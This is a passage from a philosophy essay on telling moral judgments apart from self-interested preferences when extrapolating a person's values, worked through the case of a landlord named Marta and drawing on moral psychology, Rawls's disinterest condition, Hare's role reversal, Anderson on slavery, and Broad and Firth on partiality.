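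To apply the test to Marta, an interviewer would first ask her whether the cap would still be unjust if the council passed it and the courts upheld it. If she says yes, her judgment doesn't depend on authority. But her wish for higher rents doesn't depend on authority either, since no vote would stop her from wanting the money. Turiel designed his test to separate morality from convention, and he asked about authority only after a child had called something wrong. Asking whether something is wrong is the step that screens out preferences. The test is more useful for the statement about her son. If Marta would drop it as soon as the landlords' association adopted a rule of first come, first served, then she was only describing how landlords usually do things.

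There is a good deal of evidence against Turiel's claim that judgments with the moral pattern concern harm, injustice or rights. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, also gave moral answers about a widow who regularly ate fish, which their American participants thought was fine. Turiel replied that the Hindus did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Jonathan Haidt then asked people directly whether anyone was hurt in cases like a family eating its dead dog, and many moralised acts that hurt nobody. Neither Shweder's team nor Haidt used exactly Turiel's questions, but two more recent studies by Berniūnas and colleagues kept close to them and still found moral answers about acts that the participants themselves called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry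 treats the cross-cultural question as open.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, challenged the distinction by looking for harmful acts that people judge as they would a breach of convention. They noticed that nearly all the earlier experiments had used playground misdeeds, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. So they gave 1,635 adults online a wider range of cases, with each person reading two versions of one case. 44% said it was OK for a teacher to spank a disruptive pupil when the law and the principal allowed it, but only 5% when they forbade it. For a sergeant who roughed up commando trainees in mock interrogations, the figures were 58% and 9%. Many people also accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004.

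These results are not clear-cut, because in most of the cases the answers depended on which version people read first. Kelly and colleagues say that they don't know how to interpret this. Turiel could also reply that he was describing simple cases, whereas spanking and military training have a purpose that competes with the harm. But that reply doesn't help with Marta's judgment, because a rent cap also involves competing purposes. She might think that the cap is unjust in her city, where people bought buildings under the old rules, but fair in a city that capped rents before anyone now living bought a building there. Turiel's test would classify her judgment as a matter of convention, even though she is thinking about broken expectations, which are a moral consideration.

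### Felt moral conviction

Another option is to let people classify their own attitudes. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) review research on this approach in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*. They sort attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives, and argue that no issue belongs to one group by nature. Some people's attitude to abortion is a moral conviction, for example, while others simply prefer to have it available in case of an unwanted pregnancy. Researchers typically ask people how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

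People who report stronger moral convictions also tend to treat their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues) and universally valid (0.44). These correlations are substantial for survey research, but even the larger one means that differences in conviction account for only a quarter of the differences in perceived objectivity, so many people must have one mark without the other. There is also some evidence from behaviour. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.

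Marta would probably report a strong conviction about the cap and none about her wish for higher rents. She might hesitate about her son and choose the middle of the scale. That answer is reasonable, since Skitka and colleagues think conviction comes in degrees, but it means a discount can't depend on a sharp border between judgments and preferences.

The more serious difficulty is that self-interest may influence how people classify their attitudes. The review describes a model of moralisation in which people who enjoy eating meat resist seeing it as a moral question and find justifications for treating it as a matter of taste. Similarly, Marta could treat what the city does to her rents as a question of justice, and what she charges a desperate family as a business decision. Both classifications favour her, and a discount that covered only what she calls moral would miss her view of what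 she charges.

### Holding others to it

People can want different things without thinking that anyone has made a mistake. Marta wants higher rents and doesn't think worse of her tenants for wanting lower ones. But if a tenant votes for the rent cap, she may think that he has helped to do something unjust and should have known it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a similar point when he wrote that people cannot escape a moral obligation by consulting their own self-interested desires.

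This mark is the closest to what we ordinarily mean by a moral judgment, and it also clarifies Marta's statement about her son. If she would blame another landlord for letting his flat to a stranger while his own son was looking for one, she believes that parents have a duty to favour their children in such cases. If she wouldn't blame him, her "should" means only that she is permitted to favour her son and wants to.

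Blaming someone is different from wanting them to be forced to comply, though. We can think it wrong to break a promise to a friend without wanting the police to intervene. Willingness to punish is also a poor guide, because people punish breaches of convention too, which is why Turiel's school rejects it as a criterion. And it is easy for Marta to blame people who want to cut her income. Her blame would be better evidence of a moral judgment if she also blamed another landlord who lobbied for a rent cap on his competitors' buildings, or blamed herself for once voting for a cap on shop rents when she was renting a shop.

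### The economists' two sets of preferences

Economists usually describe people by what they prefer, so some of them treat moral judgments and personal preferences as two kinds of preference. John Harsanyi did so in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. A person's subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, whether selfish or generous. Her ethical preferences are those she would have if she considered society impersonally, choosing between situations as if she had an equal chance of ending up as anybody in them. Harsanyi allowed that people might do this only in rare moments. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes the passage where he concludes, from this definition of ethical preferences and some axioms of rational choice, that such preferences must rank situations by the average of people's utilities.

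Suppose the cap would make each of twenty tenants one unit of well-being better off and Marta ten units worse off. Her subjective preference is against it. If she had an equal chance of being any of these 21 people, she would expect to gain (20 − 10)/21, or about half a unit, so her ethical preference is for the cap. Now suppose fifteen more people would each lose one unit because the cap discouraged a developer from building the flats they would have rented. The expected result becomes (20 − 10 − 15)/36, a small loss, so her ethical preference is against the cap, which shows that an ethical preference can coincide with a person's own interest.

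But this calculation gives the judgment Marta would make if she were a utilitarian, which needn't be her actual moral judgment. She thinks that the cap takes her property without compensation, and she might think so even if it raised average well-being. Harsanyi's definition excludes moral judgments of this kind, except perhaps as preferences to be averaged.

Amartya Sen's distinction in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" is closer to how people think. If someone else's torture makes you sick and you try to stop it, Sen calls this sympathy, because stopping it also relieves you. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, he calls this commitment. A clear case of commitment is choosing something you expect to be worse for you than an available alternative. Marta's loss-making tenancy may be an example.

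Her view of the cap is a less clear case, because acting on it would make her richer. Sen noted that a committed choice can also happen to be the best one for the person making it. He suggested counting a choice as commitment if she would have made it in at least some circumstances where it wasn't best for her. This is the right kind of question to ask about Marta, but answering it requires knowing what she would do in a situation she isn't in.

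Mark Sagoff, a philosopher who criticised the use of economics in environmental policy, distinguished what a person wants as a consumer from what she thinks as a citizen. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed the resort and few wanted to hike there, but nearly all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff argued that how much people would pay can measure what they want as consumers, but that it is a mistake to measure their opinions as citizens this way, because those opinions need to be supported by reasons.

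We can't detect moral judgments by whether people refuse to put a price on them. If the city offered to make up Marta's lost rent, she might well withdraw her objection, which looks like the behaviour of a consumer. But her objection was that the city was taking something without paying for it, so payment would remove the injustice as she sees it.

### The car that sacrifices its passenger

A later series of surveys found the same split that Sagoff had reported anecdotally among his students. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about self-driving cars that must either kill their passenger or run over pedestrians. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100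 (minimise deaths), they gave a median answer of 85. In a second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so respondents didn't favour sacrificing passengers regardless of how many lives it would save.

In the third survey, participants imagined themselves in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a family member in the car, their average rating of the sacrifice stayed above the midpoint of the scale. They also rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In a fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as one they would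 buy.

These people were answering two questions, one about what is right and one about what they wanted to buy. Someone can consistently think that cars should minimise deaths and not want to buy one that does, just as she can support a tax and dislike paying it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would like others to buy the car that she avoids herself. The answers also suggest that a personal stake doesn't always bias a moral judgment, though the stake here was far more remote than in the bargaining experiments, where people could win real money.

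The purchase figures are hypothetical too, and the respondents weren't a representative sample. People may also act differently when driving than their stated buying preferences suggest. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car and found that they generally spared the greater number. One condition involved sacrificing oneself. But no lives were at risk, so the study doesn't show that people would buy a car that would sacrifice them.

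Neither answer needs to be discounted when extrapolating the person's values. Acting on her moral judgment would kill her in the imagined crash, so the judgment is not self-favouring, and in stating her buying preference she makes no claim on anyone else. It would be a mistake to treat both as answers to the same question, because her self-interest would then offset her own moral view.

A third answer is harder to classify. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the government should require cars to minimise deaths, most people were against it. Average agreement was between 36 and 48 out of 100, even when people imagined themselves riding alone and ten lives were at stake. The median likelihood of buying an unregulated car was 59, compared with 21 for a regulated one. Perhaps they believed that the state should not order anyone's death, which is a moral judgment, or perhaps they just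 didn't want to have to own such a car. We can't tell which from the surveys, and Marta's opposition to the cap raises the same doubt.

### The role-reversal test

The natural way to tell a moral judgment from a personal preference is to ask whether the person would judge the same way in another position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out the precise form that Hare gave this old idea. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can say "I will put A in prison" without committing himself to anything else. But if he says that he ought to put A in prison, he accepts a principle that applies to every creditor, including C. So he must be willing to go to prison himself, and he probably isn't. Hare thought the argument works even if B has no debts, because B must still accept what the principle would imply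 if he were in debt.

Suppose Marta owns the building but rents the land under it. Her principle that nobody may cap what an owner charges then implies that nobody may cap her ground rent. If she accepts this, she holds the principle. If she starts looking for differences between land and flats, some of them may be good ones, but we have reason to suspect that she was defending her income. Her wish for higher rents would reverse if she were a tenant, and there is nothing embarrassing about that. If she thinks she may favor her son for a flat, we can ask whether, if she were the stranger, she would accept losing the flat to the owner's child. Plenty of people would, so a judgment that favors one's own family can pass the test.

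A fanatic also passes this test. Hare's example is someone who believes so strongly that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison himself. Hare first conceded that his argument couldn't persuade such a person. He later argued that ideals are just universal preferences and get no more weight than other people's preferences of equal strength, so the fanatic must give up his ideal when the preferences it frustrates outweigh his own. This may answer fanaticism, but it is a bad way to find out what the fanatic values, because it replaces his outlook with a utilitarian one. It is also unnecessary for deciding whether his judgment is self-interested, since someone who would go to prison for his principle doesn't hold it for the money.

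A more practical limit is that Marta may not know what she would think as a tenant. It isn't even clear what she should imagine. If she takes on the tenant's preferences along with his flat, she will want what he wants, and no judgment that burdens anyone could pass the test. If she keeps her own preferences and only changes places, she is imagining a landlord living as a tenant. Hare ran into this problem with the thought "if I were Napoleon". He held that anyone who imagines this must give some weight to Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo, and the encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that he had described a possible situation.

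Marta's own prediction would also be suspect, since people who learn about self-serving bias tend to expect it in others. It would be better to look at what she said when she was a tenant, or to ask her about ground rents some weeks before anyone mentions the cap. Either way, she would be answering from the other position instead of imagining how she would answer.

Marta could pass the test sincerely even if she first adopted her principle because it benefited her, since she may by now believe it so thoroughly that she would apply it against herself. The test shows that she holds the principle today, but not that she would hold it if she had never bought the building. So even after her statements are sorted into judgments and preferences, self-interest may still have shaped some of the judgments.

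### Is impartiality part of the definition?

Some philosophers would settle the question by definition. Kurt Baier proposed that moral rules "must be for the good of everyone alike". If "moral" means this, a judgment that serves only Marta is not a moral judgment, however she phrases it, and Rawls's disinterest condition hardly needs a defence.

This would settle the question by definition, and in the wrong way. If Marta's view of the cap turned out to be biased, we would reclassify it as a personal preference. Personal preferences are exempt from the discount, so her view would enter the extrapolation at full weight. We would then need a second discount for preferences that their owners mistake for moral judgments, and a way to identify those preferences. The definition also confuses Frankena's two senses. Bias is a fault in a moral judgment, so a judgment with that fault is still a moral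 one. The definition would also rule out Marta's view about her son before anyone had considered whether parents may favour their children.

Rawls didn't make impartiality part of the definition. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, describe his condition as impartiality "in a very weak sense". The condition leaves the content of the judgment open.

A more modest claim about impartiality does seem right, namely that someone who calls the cap unjust implies that people who don't own flats have reason to agree with her. She may be wrong about that, or have worse reasons than she thinks, but she has made a claim that evidence of bias can count against. If a tenant tells Marta that she calls the cap unjust only because she owns the building, she will feel that she owes him an argument, whereas if he tells her that she wants higher rents only because she would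 get the money, she can simply agree.

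## Does the condition exclude people who judge that they have been wronged?

Landlords can likewise tell tenants that they only call something unjust because they would gain. Suppose Joseph, who is Black, asks about a flat, and the landlord tells him it has gone. A white colleague rings about it the next day and gets a viewing. Joseph judges that the landlord wronged him, and that nobody's colour should count against them when they look for a home. He would gain if landlords came to agree, since he still needs a flat. So the disinterest condition seems to exclude his judgment, and it would also exclude the judgments of most people who complain of an injustice to themselves.

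### Kelly and McGrath's objection

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised this objection to Rawls in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). Their example is the proposition that a person of colour should not receive lesser consideration because of her colour. Edward (2022) quotes their argument and separates its claims in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*. A person of colour has a strong interest in the proposition being true. Rawls says that we can leave aside judgments we make when we stand to gain, so it seems that she should leave this one aside when she tests principles of justice. But she is normally well justified in believing it, so it would be a mistake for her to ignore it, and an adequate method must let her test principles against it.

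The claim about her interest is slightly off, because the truth of a moral proposition doesn't benefit anyone by itself. It was already true in 1850 that colour should not count, but that didn't get anyone housing. Joseph benefits when landlords and courts accept it. The argument works just as well, though, with acceptance in place of truth. It is also a weak defence of Rawls to say that he only permits us to leave such judgments aside, because leaving them aside would still be a mistake, and permission to do so doesn't help someone avoid it.

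Kelly and McGrath think that Rawls's conditions test for the wrong properties. As Rechnitzer and Schmidt report, Kelly and McGrath say that even the judgment that one is morally required to kill at random now and then could meet those conditions. A person could presumably hold it calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain. On their view, the test should be whether a judgment has some rational support to begin with, and we can't find that out by asking who benefits from it.

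Their argument is about which beliefs are justified, but it also applies to extrapolation. If his conviction about colour is well justified, he will probably still hold it after learning and reflecting more, so an extrapolation that dropped it would get his values wrong. It may also be one of his most important convictions and have shaped much of what he thinks about fairness in general.

The objection is less persuasive for Joseph's judgment about his own case. That judgment depends on a belief about the landlord's motive, and perhaps the flat really had been let, then was relisted when somebody's deposit bounced. In the motorcycle experiments, the two sides disagreed about what was fair even though they had read the same testimony. So self-interest could well affect what Joseph thinks happened, or how much he thinks the landlord owes him, even if it has nothing to do with his view that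 colour shouldn't count.

### Can other judgments stand in for the excluded one?

Edward replies on Rawls's behalf that a person of colour can do without the judgment, because her other judgments will lead her to the same principles. Suppose Jack has murdered five people. Principles that explain why the first three murders were wrong will also explain why the other two were, so it does no harm to leave those two out. Edward then imagines a university that fires Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, although none of these affects their work. He argues that anyone who looks for principles that explain why these firings are wrong will arrive at principles that also rule out discrimination by skin colour. Joseph could likewise start from what he thinks of landlords who turn people away for being tall.

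The murders work as an example because nobody proposes a principle that protects Jack's first three victims and not the other two. But people have for centuries proposed principles that protect people of one skin colour and not another. A landlord in 1950 could agree that it is silly to refuse a man for his height, and still hold that all respectable white tenants deserve equal treatment. If everyone on the list is white, his principle fits the verdicts on height, weight and tattoos as well as Edward's does. Joseph could distinguish the two principles with a judgment about colour, but he has to leave that judgment out.

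Edward could answer that Joseph should choose better substitutes. Joseph might start from his view of a landlord who turns away a Roma family, since he isn't Roma and has less to gain. That would rule out the 1950 landlord's principle, and I see no reason a careful extrapolation couldn't use such cases. But a principle against irrelevant criteria would still miss something, because it makes refusing a man for his colour the same kind of mistake as refusing him for his tattoo. Joseph probably thinks refusing a man for his colour is much worse, partly because it keeps happening to him.

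Substitutes fail more seriously when nobody else has noticed the wrong. For example, a typist in 1960 might have an employer who keeps putting his hands on her. Everyone in the office agrees that people should not touch each other against their will, so in a sense the verdict already follows from what they believe. But her colleagues call it flirting and don't realize that the principle applies. Somebody has to tell them that it isn't flirting. The typist is best placed to do so, and she has an obvious stake in being believed.

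She may also lack the concepts to describe what is happening to her, which Rechnitzer and Schmidt, citing the philosopher Miranda Fricker, call "hermeneutical injustice". They point out that a strong emotion can draw attention to an injustice that a calm person would overlook, yet Rawls also leaves aside judgments we make when we are upset. He leaves aside hesitant judgments too, although someone who thought homosexuality was not a sin when nearly everyone else thought it was might well have been hesitant. A gay man at that time could have been frightened, unsure and personally affected, and so have failed each of Rawls's tests.

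Edward concedes part of this in a footnote. He writes that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they may need explicit rules against discrimination, and that Rawls's philosophy seems unsuited to that kind of historical sensitivity. This is a large concession, because race is the case his reply was supposed to handle.

### Would she agree if it didn't affect her?

Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that Kelly and McGrath read Rawls uncharitably. On their reading, a person should look at her judgment as neutrally as she can and ask whether she would still agree with it if it didn't affect her. The condition excludes the judgment only if she holds it solely because of her own interests. It therefore tests for purely self-interested judgments rather than for self-favouring ones, and Joseph passes easily if he would be just as angry on behalf of the Roma family.

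The word "exclusively" makes the test very easy to pass, because hardly anyone holds a moral judgment only because it benefits them. In the division games, people adopted the profitable rule of fairness when they could also defend it, and Marta has her argument about property and compensation. So this reading no longer excludes Joseph's judgment, but it excludes almost nobody else's either. Changing "exclusively" to "mainly" would require a way to measure how much of a judgment is due to self-interest, which neither Joseph nor Marta can report reliably.

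Asking whether a person would agree if she weren't affected is also a problem because being wronged gives her information that other people don't have, as well as a motive to complain. If Joseph were white, he might never have noticed how often landlords turn Black applicants away, and he might not believe the people who told him. So his answer could be that he would not have agreed. That would count against his judgment, even though the difference would come from what he knew and not from what he stood to gain.

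It would be better to let Joseph keep his knowledge and ask him what he would say about a landlord who did this to someone else. This is a variant of the role-reversal test that changes the victim and leaves the judge in his own position. It would also work for the typist, who could ask herself what she'd think if she saw her employer treat a new colleague that way.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt aren't satisfied with their own charitable reading. They ask whether an immediate judgment like "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to go through such an examination before it counts at all. They argue that we can only find out by inquiry whether the judgment rests purely on self-interest, and for this and other reasons they reject any prior selection of judgments.

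### Excluding both sides

A defender of Rawls could accept that the condition excludes Joseph's judgment, and point out that it excludes the landlord's too. In a debate about slavery, it would have excluded the judgments of both the slaves and the planters. Because the planters had much more influence, excluding both groups might have helped the people who were wronged.

This only makes sense for a method that pools many people's judgments. If we extrapolate one person at a time, leaving the landlord's judgment out of the landlord's extrapolation doesn't make up for what is missing from Joseph's. Even for a group, it works only if removing the judgments of the people who have a stake also removes the bias.

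The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied the abolition of slavery to understand how people correct biased moral beliefs. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she argues that social power biases moral judgment and that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to correct this. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she says she expects this bias because powerful people can impose moral rules on others who have little choice but to go along, so the rules will tend to suit the powerful.

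Many slaveholders, she says, sincerely believed they were doing right. They wrote volume after volume claiming that slaves were content and better off than the "wage slaves" of the North, because no owner would cast them out when the price of cotton fell. This is a claim about how slaves felt and lived, so the disinterest condition, which covers moral judgments, wouldn't exclude it. If we removed a planter's judgment that slavery was just, he would soon reach it again as long as he believed that slaves were happy. The Golden Rule wouldn't stop him either, because he could imagine himself as a contented slave and find nothing to object to.

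Current (2022) retells the abolitionist and former slave Frederick Douglass's account of how owning people changed Sophia Auld. She had never owned slaves before and was kind to him at first, but she slowly became an angry and harsh master. This is one witness's account of how one person changed, and it concerns her conduct more than her opinions. Still, it fits the experiments in which people's sense of fairness shifted once they had a side.

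Much of the bias, though, was in people who had no stake. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted to abolish slavery, but so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. He feared that immediate freedom would wreck the economy and cost slaveholders their fortunes. Yet he wanted women's rights recognised at once. Anderson concludes that he was biased against Black slaves.

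Her conclusion isn't the only possible one, because Condorcet may have thought that giving women the vote wouldn't bankrupt anyone. But then he was treating the planters' fortunes as a reason to keep other people enslaved, even though he owned no plantation. As a man, he had something to lose from women's equality. If we excluded judgments based on personal stakes, we would therefore exclude his judgment about women, the better of the two, and keep his judgment about slaves. A rule that excluded both slaves and planters would have left the question of slavery to people like him.

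### Protest and solitary reflection

Anderson thinks the bias was corrected mostly through action by the people it harmed and their allies. Slaves escaped, walked off the plantation without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Some wrote about what they had been through. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She calls such practices contention, and thinks they work because powerful people can ignore an argument more easily than a disruption of their daily lives.

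As a contractualist, Anderson holds that the right moral principles are those everyone could accept together. On this view, every act of resistance by slaves was evidence that slavery failed this test, because it showed that they did not accept it. The disinterest condition would exclude the judgments these acts expressed.

But planters didn't accept abolition either, and they went to war over it. Marta may refuse to comply with a rent cap. So refusal can't show which side is right unless we have another reason to give one side's refusal more weight. Anderson offers better evidence. She notes that a continuous stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This is strong evidence against the claim that slaves were better off enslaved. Rawls's condition would let a judge with no stake use it, even though it comes from the actions of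 people who had one.

*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) begins with William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who owned slaves and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835, he read a textbook chapter in which Francis Wayland argued that slavery violated the slaves' right to personal liberty. The argument shook him, and he found that he could not refute it without giving up his republican principles. He went on defending slavery at first but later became an abolitionist.

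Suppose we had tried to extrapolate Brisbane's values in 1834. If we had followed Rawls and set aside his view of slavery, we would have been left with his republican principles, which would have pointed toward what he came to believe. The disinterest condition would have worked very well for Brisbane, but much less well for a planter whose other beliefs were as bad as his view of slavery. Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, because many white people on both sides shared racist and authoritarian premises and read the Bible accordingly.

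Anderson's case for protest over reflection has weaknesses. It rests mainly on the history of slavery, where argument, resistance, economic change and war happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Protest also isn't always needed, since animals and small children have gained legal protection without organising. And protest can change what people do without correcting their judgment. In Anderson's own account of the civil rights movement, northern businesses pressed the southern branches of department stores to desegregate, which was a great improvement, but they did so because the publicity was bad for business.

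Anderson claims that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected helps to try out new arrangements and decide what the results mean. If she is even partly right, an extrapolation shouldn't leave Marta to think by herself. Levinson (2015), in *It's (Still) All In Our Heads*, suggests a way to bring this closer to Rawls, which she calls grounded reflective equilibrium. She thinks that philosophers should go out and listen to people in unjust situations, but that they must in the end assess what they hear for themselves, as they would any other reason. The reflection we imagine for Marta could likewise include long conversations with Joseph and with tenants who can't pay.

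Anderson would probably be sceptical of this. She says in the interview that people often deliberate carefully, act, and then regret it, and that merely imagined deliberation deserves even less trust. If Marta only imagines an angry tenant, she can also imagine him giving up. The extrapolation would have to predict how she would respond to a real tenant who kept coming back, which is much harder than predicting her response to an argument.

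### Who has no stake?

Slavery affected far more people than slaves and their owners. Northern mills spun the cotton, shoppers bought the cheap sugar, and free labourers worried about competing with people who were paid nothing. If any gain or loss disqualifies a person from judging, hardly anybody in the country could have judged slavery. Levinson similarly argues that every actual group of moral reasoners leaves out some people with a legitimate claim or is biased in some way.

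"Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (Rawls 1951) limits the condition to immediate and personal gains, which would readmit many of these people. But it also requires judges to know the interests in conflict, preferably from experience, and a shopper in Boston had no experience of being a slave. Former tenants have such knowledge and no longer have a stake, but Joseph can't lose his stake in the same way, because he will always be Black. Even after he was free, Douglass had a stake in how Americans treated Black people.

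Bystanders can learn a lot from testimony. Douglass told his readers how, at nine, he stood in a line with twenty-eight others while appraisers priced them like livestock. Current credits him with helping readers see how slavery dehumanised people. A defender of the condition who wanted to accept what Douglass reported but set aside what he concluded from it would find the two hard to separate. Saying that the appraisers treated a child like a pig already explains most of what was wrong with what they did, and a reader who distrusts Douglass's judgment because he has a stake in the matter will probably distrust his report for the same reason.

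So Kelly and McGrath are right that a person's stake in a judgment is not enough to exclude it. Excluding every such judgment would remove some people's best-supported convictions, and sometimes the judgment of the only person who has noticed a wrong, while keeping the prejudices of people like Condorcet. But a stake is still a good reason to check what else supports a judgment. Joseph's view about colour has support because he applies it to people he has nothing to gain from, and because others come to share it when they learn what he knows. We can look for the same kind of support for any self-favouring judgment.

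Exempting everyone who feels wronged from this check would be a mistake, because Marta feels wronged too. According to Medical Xpress, Sawaoka, Hughes and Ambady (2015) found that power makes people more sensitive to unfairness against themselves, and that people without power are slower to perceive it. Such an exemption might therefore help landlords more than tenants.

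## Is favouring one's family or group a bias or a value?

Marta is unlikely to profit from her judgment about her son, since he would probably pay less for the vacant flat than a stranger would. So Rawls's no-gain test gives us no clear reason to set her judgment aside, though a stranger who lost the flat to her son would be unlikely to call her disinterested. We need to know whether her partiality is one of her values or distorts them, as her rents may distort her view of the cap.

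### Self-interest, love and a general rule

When Marta says that her son should get the flat, she could have different reasons. She may want him in the building because he would carry her shopping and keep an eye on the boiler, which would benefit her. She may care about him and want him to have a home, whether or not it benefits her. Or she may believe that all parents, including the landlord across the street, are allowed to put their own children first.

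Love for one's family is different from self-interest, although a person expresses both with the word "my". The English philosopher C. D. Broad distinguishes them in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942). He defines ethical egoism as the view that a person's main obligation is to himself. Ethical neutralism holds that nobody has special duties to himself or to anyone else as such, and that everyone should produce the greatest balance of good over bad experiences, no matter who has them. Broad thinks common-sense morality is neither of these, and calls it "self-referential altruism". It is altruism because it often requires a person to give up some of her own happiness, and self-referential because the people she must give it up for are related to her in some special way. Broad pictures each person at the centre of a set of circles, with her parents, children, loved ones and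 benefactors in the innermost circle, and the people and animals to whom she owes only common humanity in the outermost.

People think about family loyalty and selfishness differently, which suggests that family loyalty isn't just selfishness on a larger scale. According to Broad, people ordinarily expect a parent to sacrifice a good deal of her own well-being for a moderate gain to her child. But they see hardly any duty to make oneself happy, perhaps because most people need no encouragement to do so.

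He also explains what makes one obligation more urgent than another. Marta's obligation to her son is more urgent than her obligation to a stranger if she should secure a minimum for her son before considering the stranger. The higher this minimum, the more urgent the obligation. So the strength of her judgment depends on her son's situation. If he is sleeping on a friend's sofa, he is probably below any reasonable minimum. But if he has a decent flat and would like one with a balcony, while the stranger's family is living in a hostel, self-referential altruism may not support her at all.

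Broad illustrates the general rule with national loyalty. He observes that English people think a German should make sacrifices for Germany, even when this is bad for England, and that Germans think the same about the English. The saner citizens of both countries agree on this even during a war. Broad takes this agreement to suggest that people have a genuine but limited obligation to their own nation, and not just a prejudice in its favour.

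Marta could make the same argument if she lets the landlord across the street favour his daughter. But two landlords may well agree on a rule that suits them both. The rule disadvantages people whose parents own no flats, and they get nothing in return for accepting it. Marta's agreement with the other landlord shows that she is consistent, but her judgment would be better supported if she also accepted the rule in cases where it kept her son from getting a flat.

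### An observer without a son

In his 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer", the American philosopher Roderick Firth described an imaginary judge who helps to separate Marta's love for her son from the general rule. He proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that this ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and is consistent, dispassionate and disinterested, but is otherwise a normal person.

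Firth's disinterested observer can have any interests except those that can't be stated without a proper name or a word such as "my", "here" or "now". For example, he can want children to be safe, but he can't have a special wish for Marta's son to be safe.

The observer therefore can't hold that "my son comes first", even if the son's name replaces "my son". But he could accept that "parents should put their own children first" without caring more about one family than another, because the principle doesn't refer to anyone in particular. It means that for any parent and any child, if the child is hers, she should put that child first. His disinterestedness doesn't settle whether he would accept this principle.

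Other rules without names pass the same test, including unattractive ones such as "Everyone should look after himself." The philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that egoism contradicts itself, because it seems to make each man's good the only good. Broad replies that an egoist can consistently say that he should pursue his own good and that other people should pursue theirs. Neutralism passes too, so we can't use Firth's condition to decide whether Marta's rule is better than the view that her son counts for no more than anybody else's.

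Firth's observer also has no children of his own. That is fine for a standard of rightness, but if we replaced Marta with him when extrapolating her values, we would lose her love for her son, which is surely among the things she values most. It would be better to use Firth's condition only to separate her moral judgments from her personal preferences. If Marta accepts the general rule, her judgment is a moral one that doesn't depend on whose son he is. If she rejects it, she may still want her son to have the flat, but that is a personal preference.

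We should discount any claim that other people ought to put Marta's son first. Suppose he applies for a council flat, and Marta thinks the housing office should move him up the list. The housing officer isn't his parent, so the rule about parents gives the officer no reason to favour him. Unless Marta can point to something else, such as an illness, her claim rests only on his being her son.

### Does evolution discredit partiality?

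Some utilitarians think even the general rule deserves little trust. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, start from a problem in the work of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to treat everyone's good as equally important, but he couldn't find a way to decide between them when they conflict.

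De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution settles the question in favour of impartiality. Parents who fed their own children first will have left more descendants than parents who fed whichever child was hungriest. This would be so whether or not parents ought to feed their own children first, so the belief that they ought to is poorly supported by its seeming obvious to us. Caring equally about everyone would have been a handicap, so natural selection is unlikely to have directly given us the belief that we should. They suggest that we reached that belief by reasoning.

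In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Roger Crisp (2025) revisits de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper of the same title and quotes a qualification they make. They don't rule out justifying a greater obligation to our own children, but they claim that a justification can't start from the idea that we must have this obligation because we feel it so strongly.

Broad had suggested a similar explanation seventy years earlier, based on competition between societies. A society whose members will sacrifice themselves for it tends to defeat one whose members won't, but a society whose members would also do this for its enemies would not survive long. So after a long period of conflict, we should expect to find societies that admire self-sacrifice for the group but disapprove of it for outsiders. Writing during the Second World War, Broad gave Germany as his example. *Self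 and others*, his lecture on the same subject (Broad, 1971), adds sacrifices for smaller groups within a society, which could include families. This history is speculative, and Broad doesn't claim that it refutes common sense. He concludes only that common sense's rejection of neutralism is not a conclusive objection to neutralism.

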